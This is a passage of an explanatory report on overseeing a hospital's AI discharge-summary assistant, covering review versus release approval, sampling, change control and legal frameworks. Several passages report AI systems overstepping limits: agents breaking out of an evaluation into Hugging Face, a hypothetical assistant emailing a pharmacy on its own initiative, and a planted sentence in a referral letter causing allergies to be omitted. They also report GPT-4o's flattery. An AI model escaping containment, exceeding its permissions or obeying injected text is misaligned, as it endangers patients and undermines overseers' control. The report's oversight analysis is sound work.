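The reviewer can only withdraw permission, so the safety lead may stop the assistant on any ward but may not start it on a new one. This limit is deliberate, because wrongly starting the assistant could do more harm than wrongly stopping it. A needless one-day shutdown across the whole group would mean nearly 50 extra hours of writing for clinicians. If the safety lead extended the assistant to the children's wards because the adult figures looked good, children would be relying on a test that included only 40 of them.

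The Profile implies that operational review is separate from release approval but doesn't say so. NIST labels Measure 2.3, which includes sharing test results with the release authority, as work for "AI Deployment" and "TEVV", and Govern 1.5 as work for "Governance and Oversight" and "Operation and Monitoring". In MS-4.2-005, it lists deployment approval, monitoring and decommissioning separately among the decisions that should take account of public feedback.

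The labels are fairly weak evidence of separation, though. NIST also assigns the go/no-go thresholds of Govern 1.3 to "Governance and Oversight", so governance and oversight work appears in both review and release approval. The labels also describe tasks, and one person can perform several. An organisation can let the same manager approve a system and review it without departing from any action in the Profile.

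ISO/IEC 42001 separates the two more clearly. Its Annex A, a list of controls from which organisations select, has one control for deployment and another for operation and monitoring. The deployment control calls for a documented plan and for meeting the relevant requirements before release. The operation control covers performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. An organisation that leaves out a control has to justify the omission, so a certified hospital would struggle to present its deployment records as evidence of monitoring. The standard doesn't require a different person for each control either.

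### What a monthly sample can detect

Suppose the medical director renews the approval in September and extends it in stages, and by December the whole group uses the assistant. Pharmacists checked every summary from the first two wards, but there are now 8,000 summaries a month. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours, so the hospital checks a random 400, which takes about 67 hours.

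Suppose also that 0.5% of signed summaries still contain a wrong or missing medicine, usually a minor one. That is 40 summaries a month. The sample would contain two of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is:

0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

In about one month out of eight, the safety lead would therefore report a clean sample while 40 patients had faulty letters. The safety lead could also mistake chance for a rise in the error rate, because about one month in seven would produce a sample with at least four errors, twice the usual rate or more, even if nothing had changed.

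The hospital has to choose how many errors will trigger an investigation, and no choice is comfortable:

| Investigate if the sample has at least | Chance of a false alarm (true rate still 0.5%) | Chance of noticing that the rate has doubled to 1% | Chance of noticing a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors | 32% | 76% | 99% |
| 4 errors | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| 6 errors | 2% | 21% | 81% |

Four errors is a reasonable trigger for an investigation that takes a day or two, but a poor one for switching the assistant off, since false alarms would shut it down more than once a year. The safety lead can also add up three months of samples. If the trigger is ten errors in 1,200 summaries, a false alarm happens in about 8% of quarters, and a doubled error rate is detected about three-quarters of the time. By then, though, the extra errors would have affected about 120 more letters.

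A group-wide total can also hide a serious local problem. Suppose one ward accounts for a twentieth of all discharges, so about 20 of its summaries end up in the sample. If that ward's error rate rises from 0.5% to 10%, the expected total rises only from two to about four, the same as if the whole group's rate had doubled. The safety lead should therefore record the ward beside each error. At the usual rate, a given ward of this size would produce two errors by chance in only about one month in 220. Across twenty such wards, this would happen about once a year, so two errors from one ward justify looking at that ward's notes rather than stopping the assistant.

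Random sampling is poor at catching the rarest and worst errors with any practical sample size. The hospital depends on corrections, complaints and incident reports to find those errors, which are less systematic than sampling but can come from any of the 8,000 summaries.

### When a change needs a new approval

Three of the Profile's suggested actions involve revisiting the original decision once a system is in operation. One of them, MS-2.5-006, is to regularly review a system's safeguards, including the organisation's original reasons for judging it safe. One of the medical director's reasons in June was that pharmacists would check every signed summary, but they stopped when the whole group began using the assistant. Unless somebody recorded a new reason, the approval depends on a safeguard that no longer exists, and a reviewer who only counted errors wouldn't notice.

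In MP-4.1-008, NIST suggests re-evaluating risks when adapting a model to a new domain, and using a warning system to detect when people are using the model where the old assumptions may not hold. Use can shift in this way without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a surgical ward on the approved list might start taking dialysis patients, who need different doses of many drugs. Checking the list wouldn't reveal the change, because the ward's name stays the same. Software could count dialysis patients each month and alert the safety lead when their share exceeds that in the original test.

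MG-3.1-003, the action on untested uses of third-party models, also suggests reassessing risks after fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen examples) or connecting it to documents from which it can retrieve information. If the hospital fine-tuned the model on its own old letters to improve the style, the model might also learn to leave out stopped medicines, as some doctors had done in those letters.

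In these actions, NIST uses words such as "re-assess" and "re-evaluate" but never mentions a new approval. An organisation could reassess a fine-tuned model, find that it had got worse, file the result and keep using the model. To prevent this, the organisation needs its own rule that staff must send such results to the release authority.

European law has such a rule for high-risk systems, although those duties aren't yet in force. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, only after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the developer didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change can take on the developer's duties. The Act also requires developers to carry out post-market monitoring by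 collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life, including some from deployers.

The hospital could sort its own changes like this:

| Change | New release approval? | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces model version 3.2 | Yes | Runs a full test |
| The team fine-tunes the model on the group's letters | Yes | Runs a full test, including for faults the old version didn't have |
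| A ward outside the approval wants to use the assistant | Yes | Tests on that ward's patients |
| An engineer rewords the instructions | Yes, a short one | Compares drafts from both versions on the same notes |
| An update to the record software changes how notes arrive | If medicines or doses in the drafts change | Compares drafts from before and after |
| Winter brings more patients to approved wards | No | Checks that clinicians still have four minutes a draft |
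| A new clinical safety lead starts | No | Updates the role record and the inventory entry |
| The hospital lowers the cap from 15 drafts a shift to 10 | No | Records the new limit |

The size of a change is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. Suppose a designer moves the "Accept" button to the top of the screen, above the list of stopped medicines, without changing the model, the instructions or the notes. The medical director approved the assistant on condition that clinicians see that list, and they can now sign without scrolling down to it. The change weakens that condition, so it needs a new approval.

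Urgent repairs are another hard case. When the safety lead found the missing decimal point, the quickest fix was to change the note-fetching software that evening, without time to test the change. The hospital can avoid both the dangerous fault and an untested repair by leaving the assistant off while the team tests. An organisation that can't switch its system off, such as one that uses AI to sort emergency calls, would need a temporary approval that a deputy can give at any hour and that expires after a day or two.

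### What practitioners find hard about monitoring

Official guidance on monitoring is less developed than guidance on testing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026, NIST AI 800-4) collects problems that practitioners raised at three workshops in spring 2025 and in 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. The hospital's monthly sample mostly covers the first. It wouldn't reveal that clinicians had started signing drafts after forty seconds, which belongs under human interaction.

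Participants described a lack of trusted standards for what to measure, and said organisations need a performance baseline before they can decide how much deviation should trigger action. Correct answers to compare the output with are often late, expensive or unavailable. At the hospital, a pharmacist can compare a summary with the notes in ten minutes, but a company whose chatbot gives career advice might wait years to find out whether the advice was good.

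Participants also mentioned organisational obstacles, namely cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and the difficulty of keeping up with rapid releases from vendors. They doubted that pop-up surveys would help, because most users ignore them and unhappy users are more likely to answer. Comments on how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean researchers have neglected the subject.

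The report collects opinions, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but can't show how common each problem is or which method works best. It also leaves open several questions that an organisation has to answer before it can write a review policy, including who should monitor, who should fix the problems found and what should trigger a re-evaluation. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" NIST's page on the report also lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing as unsettled questions.

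On frequency, a rough calculation gets the hospital quite far. If a new fault causes *r* extra errors a month, starts at a random time and comes to light at the next review, then on average:

errors before the review = *r* × *T* / 2

Here *T* is the number of months between reviews. A fault that causes ten wrong doses a month would cause about five before a monthly review, 15 before a quarterly one and 60 before an annual one. The true numbers could be higher, because a review can miss the fault. Even these figures make an annual review hard to defend for anything that handles doses, though it may be fine for the canteen menus.

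The division of responsibility was still unsettled in November 2026, when NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop about managing AI incidents. The workshop, with more than 400 participants, covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It followed from the AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, workshop slides, 2026). NIST lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work, along with monitoring, evidence collection and an update to its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. Until that work is done, the hospital has to settle in its contract who investigates when a wrong dose might have come from the supplier's model.

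### Incident response before release

For capable agents, some operational review now begins before a release exists. In October 2026, three US government bodies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially models that haven't been deployed or that have reduced safeguards.

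The preparation stage bears most directly on how to run a test. It includes giving agents only the access they need, limiting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and discarding computing infrastructure after one use. Security staff should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, which is sensible after agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face in July. For the same reason, a log of incidents during testing belongs in the evidence for release approval.

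NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker, so it wouldn't cover a case where a hidden sentence in a referral letter made the hospital's assistant leave out a patient's allergies. It also wouldn't cover an ordinary wrong dose. It probably would cover an experimental version of the assistant that emailed the pharmacy on its own initiative, in breach of its limits. The hospital therefore needs a much broader definition for its own incident log.

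Two of the practices would suit almost any deployer. One is to give affected outsiders a channel for reporting incidents. With such a channel, the family doctor's message would not have sat in the general inbox for three days. The other is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity, which makes restarting a step with its own checks, as it is at the hospital.

### Whether to keep the two apart

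The main argument for separating review from approval is that people tend to defend their own decisions. The safety lead did not approve the release, so has no such decision to defend. If the medical director, who approved it in June, also ran the monthly review, every wrong dose would count slightly against that decision, and the director would be tempted to attribute four errors to chance.

Separation also brings in new evidence. Release tests cover the faults that testers thought of, so repeating them every month would keep missing the others. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and the flattery in its GPT-4o update became obvious only once ordinary users had the model. A reviewer who starts from complaints and corrections is more likely to find faults that nobody predicted.

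But when review is separate from approval, reviewers may not learn what the testers found. The people who tested the assistant know that it sometimes copies an old dose from a referral letter, but a reviewer who has never read their report may spend a week investigating the first such case. Each side may also rely too much on the other. The medical director may approve a doubtful version because the monthly review is expected to catch any problems, and the safety lead may dismiss a few odd drafts because the version passed its tests. The hospital can reduce both dangers by having a tester attend the first few reviews and by listing in the decision record which risks the approval leaves to the review.

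A small clinic with one pharmacist may not be able to have different people make the two decisions. The pharmacist can still make them on different dates, using different evidence, and record each one separately. A colleague from another clinic could look over both once a year. This provides less independence but keeps the most useful part of the separation, because the pharmacist has to look at what happened in use before deciding to continue.

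A more fundamental objection is that the scheme assumes a fixed version, which one person approves and another then monitors, but suppliers may update their models frequently. If the supplier updated its model every week, running the full test of 600 drafts each time would take 5,200 hours a year, about the work of three full-time pharmacists. The hospital would either stop testing properly or keep using an old version with known faults.

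A workable answer is to approve a procedure for updates in advance, much as the EU AI Act exempts changes the developer planned for in the original assessment. The medical director could allow an update to go live if the comparison the team already uses for reworded instructions finds no more than 30 drafts with different medicines or doses, and a pharmacist judges all the differences harmless. That takes at most five hours a week, or 260 a year. Each update should be compared with the last fully tested version, not the previous week's. If each weekly update made the assistant leave out medicines in another 0.1% of drafts, no comparison with the previous week's version would look alarming, but the omission rate would rise by about five percentage points in a year.

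This only works if the hospital knows that an update has happened. In GV-6.2-007, NIST suggests considering changes to a system over time when reviewing vendor contracts, and a notice period is the obvious clause to request. As a check on the supplier, the hospital could run the same 50 sets of old notes through the assistant every night. If chance variation usually alters the medicines or doses in about two drafts, and one night they differ in twelve, something has almost certainly changed, even if the version number is the same. The safety lead can then pause the assistant and phone the supplier.

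The hospital's contract fixes version 3.2 only until 30 June 2027. The team should ask for the replacement by early April, because a full test takes more than three weeks and may need repeating.

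## When voluntary guidance carries legal weight

NIST can't punish the hospital group for ignoring the Profile or protect it for following the Profile, but other bodies can. A legislature can write the Profile into a legal defence, and a supervisor can ask questions based on similar guidance. A customer can put the Profile in a contract, and a lawyer can use it in court as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

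### The defence in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act mentions the Profile by its full title, which is an unusually direct link between the Profile and the law. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Act on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes this as a safe harbour for defendants that substantially comply with the Profile or another recognised framework. The wording of Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* is narrower. A court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant "discovers a violation" in one of these ways:

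- through feedback from someone who believes there has been a violation;
- through testing, including red-teaming;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with the Profile or another recognised framework.

The phrase "an internal review process" is easy to miss because it comes at the end of a long clause, after the Profile's title. On this reading, the Profile makes a difference only when an internal review finds the violation. An organisation that follows the whole Profile but never discovers its own violation has no defence, while one that learns of it from a customer or a red-team test doesn't need the Profile. A court could still read the clause as generously as DLA Piper does.

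An unintended wrong dose probably wouldn't violate the Act anyway, because its bans mostly cover intentional harm, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A hospital is more likely to break the disclosure rule, which requires healthcare providers to tell patients about AI used in their care by the day treatment starts, except in an emergency. Even that rule may not apply to the discharge assistant, because providers must disclose that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system, and patients never use the assistant themselves.

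Suppose the rule does apply, and a Texas ward starts using the assistant with an old admission pack that lacks the notice. Two months later, a compliance officer finds the omission during a quarterly review. To use the defence, the hospital would need evidence on several points:

| What the hospital has to show | Useful record | Record that wouldn't help much |
|---|---|---|
| It discovered the violation | The compliance officer's dated note | A note written after the state's first letter |
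| An internal review led to the discovery | The review schedule and the completed checklist | A recollection that somebody mentioned it in a meeting |
| It substantially complied with the Profile | A list of the actions it adopted and set aside, with reasons and evidence | A policy containing only "we follow NIST" |
| It used the most recent version | The edition date beside each action number | Action numbers with no date |

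The Act doesn't define substantial compliance, and NIST expects organisations to skip actions that don't apply to them, so the number of actions adopted is a poor measure of compliance. A hospital that adopted 60 of 80 relevant actions might have a good case, but not if the other 20 included everything about testing.

The "most recent version" is still the July 2024 Profile. If NIST revises it, the Act gives organisations that followed the old version no transition period, though they could try to rely on another recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

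The defence only covers cases that the Texas attorney general brings under this Act. It wouldn't stop a patient from suing the hospital for ordinary negligence.

The Act's 60-day cure period may be more useful. The attorney general has to notify the violator in writing and can't sue if, within 60 days, the violator fixes the problem, sends a written statement with documents showing how it did so, and makes any policy changes needed to prevent another violation. The hospital could correct its admission packs in a day, but it would still need records to show that it had. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that isn't fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

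Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, point out that the Act bans only a few intentional harms but expands the state's powers to investigate. After a complaint through the state's online form, the attorney general may demand a description of a system's purpose, inputs, outputs, known limitations, performance measures and monitoring. The hospital's inventory entry, test report and role records already cover nearly all of that. The attorney general may also ask what type of data was used to train the model, but the hospital could only show that its supplier doesn't disclose it.

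### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado had planned a broader defence. Its 2024 AI Act required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, which they could demonstrate by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's Framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the Act was due to take effect.

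The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and has no defence based on NIST documents. Older summaries of Colorado law that mention one are out of date. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defences matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer than "reasonable care".

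A company that wrote role records and inventory entries for the old defence could also use them to meet some of its duties under the new law. This law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. Someone who gets an adverse decision can ask for human review, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, access to the relevant evidence and the authority to override the decision, and mustn't simply default to the system's output. Deployers must also keep records of their compliance, which may include version identifiers and change logs, for at least three years.

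The law largely exempts healthcare organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, so most of it would not apply to the discharge assistant. Hospitals still have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and the exemption doesn't cover hiring. If the hospital group used a model to rank job applicants in Colorado, it would need a reviewer who could overrule the ranking.

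The start date for enforcement is less certain. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 Act in federal court. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), as of May 2026 a court order barred the attorney general from enforcing the Act or its replacement over any violation occurring up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October kept the January start date, and the accompanying letter promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise doesn't bind future enforcement decisions. That seems right, and a business would be unwise to discard its records because of the promise.

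### Contracts and public promises

A contract can make the Profile binding where no law does. But a clause in which the hospital's supplier promises to "comply with NIST AI 600-1" would be hard to enforce, because NIST lets organisations choose which actions to take.

The hospital would do better to list the actions by number and edition and specify what the supplier must provide. For example, the supplier might have five working days to give written notice after learning of a fault that affects doses. To prove a breach, the hospital would then need to show when the supplier learned of the fault and when it sent the notice.

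The supplier may ask the hospital for an indemnity, a promise to cover the supplier's losses if somebody sues. Colorado's new law voids some indemnity clauses that protect a company from liability for its own unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't affect most other contract terms. A hospital could still agree to pay for harm caused by a fault in the supplier's model, so its lawyers should look for such a clause before it signs.

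A regulator could also treat it as deceptive if the group falsely claims on its website to follow the Profile. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programmes for protecting personal data from Europe. The FTC generally has no such power over non-profit hospitals, but state attorneys general enforce similar laws.

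### Bank examiners and their questions

Banks have long worked with guidance that isn't law but that supervisors use when checking their work. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017.

The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13, covers quantitative models such as credit scores and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also states that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not complying. The agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative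 AI and agents.

For more than six months, a bank therefore had new guidance for its credit scores but no equivalent for a chatbot, whose risks it still had to manage. On 4 November, the OCC issued its framework for examiners as Bulletin 2026-54. The framework's sixteen components include human-in-the-loop controls, testing, and documentation.

The components overlap considerably with the hospital's records. Before deploying a system, a bank may document its purpose, what it can access, and when a person has to review or suspend it, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It may also keep a complete inventory and give someone authority to grant approval at important stages. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the possible consequences of failure rather than how advanced they are. A simple agent that can start payments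 might therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

None of this is compulsory. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

An examiner's question can be hard to ignore even when the framework is voluntary. Suppose an examiner asks who can stop a bank's payment agent overnight, and nobody knows. The framework doesn't require the bank to have a role record, but the bank still has to control the risks of making payments, so the examiner could criticise it for weak control of payments without relying on the framework.

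Some people also appear to have treated earlier guidance as a rule. In 2025, the OCC clarified that its model risk guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year and that nobody should interpret it that way. The OCC would have had little reason to publish this clarification if nobody had interpreted the guidance as a requirement.

Banks therefore probably need to have an answer to the questions, but not any particular answer. A bank might explain that nobody approves each output of a tool for drafting internal memos because mistakes in them are easy to fix. An examiner who follows the framework should be open to that explanation. If an examiner treats a missing document as a failure in itself, the bank can point to the OCC's disclaimer.

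The umbrella group for state bank supervisors published its own guide for examiners of state-chartered banks in September 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the guide could affect more banks than the OCC's framework, although many of the largest banks are national ones. A list of documents may also put more pressure on a bank than a list of topics, because a manager can talk about testing without having written anything down.

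### Investigations and lawsuits

An investigator can ask for safety records even if no law required the company to create them. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

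Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a new AI law. The demands show what the agency is investigating but don't establish that any company broke the law.

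California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The break-in is established, and OpenAI has called it a "warning shot", but California still has to prove that OpenAI could have foreseen it and that its safeguards were inadequate.

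Records from before the incident could strongly affect that argument. A written warning that the agents might escape would help California, especially if nobody had answered it. A record showing that staff had tested the isolation, found a gap and closed it would help OpenAI, though California could still argue that the test was too weak.

Voluntary guidance can also come up in an ordinary negligence case, as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. Suppose a wrong dose in a discharge summary harms a patient, who sues the hospital. The patient's lawyer could point out that NIST suggests independent assessments and that the hospital let its engineers test their own work. The hospital might reply that the Profile is voluntary and that few hospitals follow it.

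That reply may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could have warned the crews of a storm, even though most of the industry didn't supply them. By the same reasoning, a hospital that had followed every relevant NIST suggestion could still lose if a careful hospital would have done more.

### Dates in European law

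European law will make many of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, but later than planned. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the main duties shortly before the first of them were due to apply:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
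| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a European hospital group's AI assistant counted as high-risk because it was a medical device, the group's oversight duties would start in August 2028. The assistant's model supplier could face enforcement much sooner, because the AI Office has had powers over developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

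Following the Profile won't give the group a defence like the one in Texas. The Act presumes that a high-risk system meets its requirements if the system follows the relevant European harmonised standards, and the Profile isn't one of them. The hospital could still reuse much of the content, including the role records and test results.

### Whether records expose the people who write them

The medical director's decision record from June might alarm a hospital lawyer. It describes the trade-off as "possibly one or two dangerous errors a month in drafts, in return for about 55 hours of clinicians' time". If that were read aloud in court after a patient had died, it would sound as though the hospital had knowingly put patients at risk to save a few hours of typing. The lawyer might advise the director to write "approved following satisfactory testing" next time.

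The worry is reasonable. If the pharmacist who asked about errors late in a shift learns that a lawyer could use the question against the hospital, they may raise their next doubt off the record or not at all. The medical director would then know less when deciding whether to release the assistant, and patients would be less safe.

But a thin record wouldn't remove most of the damaging evidence. The test report would still list the omitted medicines, the software logs would still exist, and staff could still testify. The hospital would mainly lose the explanation of its decision, making it harder to show what limits and checks the director had imposed. In Texas, it could also struggle to prove that an internal review had found a violation or that it had fixed the problem in time.

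The law, including the Texas defence, gives some protection to organisations that look for their own faults. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, so the hospital has less reason to delay a repair for fear that it will look like an admission. But many courts will still allow the investigation that led to the repair as evidence.

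A separate federal law protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations, which collect reports of medical errors and help hospitals learn from them. A review of a wrong dose might qualify if the hospital prepared it for one of these organisations. The protection doesn't cover patients' medical records or documents the hospital keeps separately for other reasons, so it probably wouldn't cover the inventory entry or the release approval.

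Lawyers can also keep confidential legal advice out of court, but that privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. Labelling the whole test report as legal advice might not work, and it would discourage the hospital from sharing the results, because the hospital might lose the privilege if it sent the report to its supplier to get the omissions fixed. It would be simpler to keep facts, decisions and reasons in ordinary records and put questions about legal liability in a separate note to the lawyers.

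Deleting records after an incident is much riskier than keeping them. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side in a lawsuit, a federal court can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to the company. The hospital can set a normal deletion schedule in advance, provided it keeps records for any legally required minimum period and stops deleting relevant ones once it expects a lawsuit.

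The medical director can also word the record more fairly, because the "one or two" was only an upper limit on errors in unchecked drafts. It could read: "We found no dangerous errors in 600 drafts. There could still be up to about two a month on these wards before clinicians and pharmacists check the summaries. We don't know how many such errors doctors make when they write summaries by hand." This version admits more uncertainty, but it would be easier to defend in court because it shows what the hospital knew and what it did about the risk.
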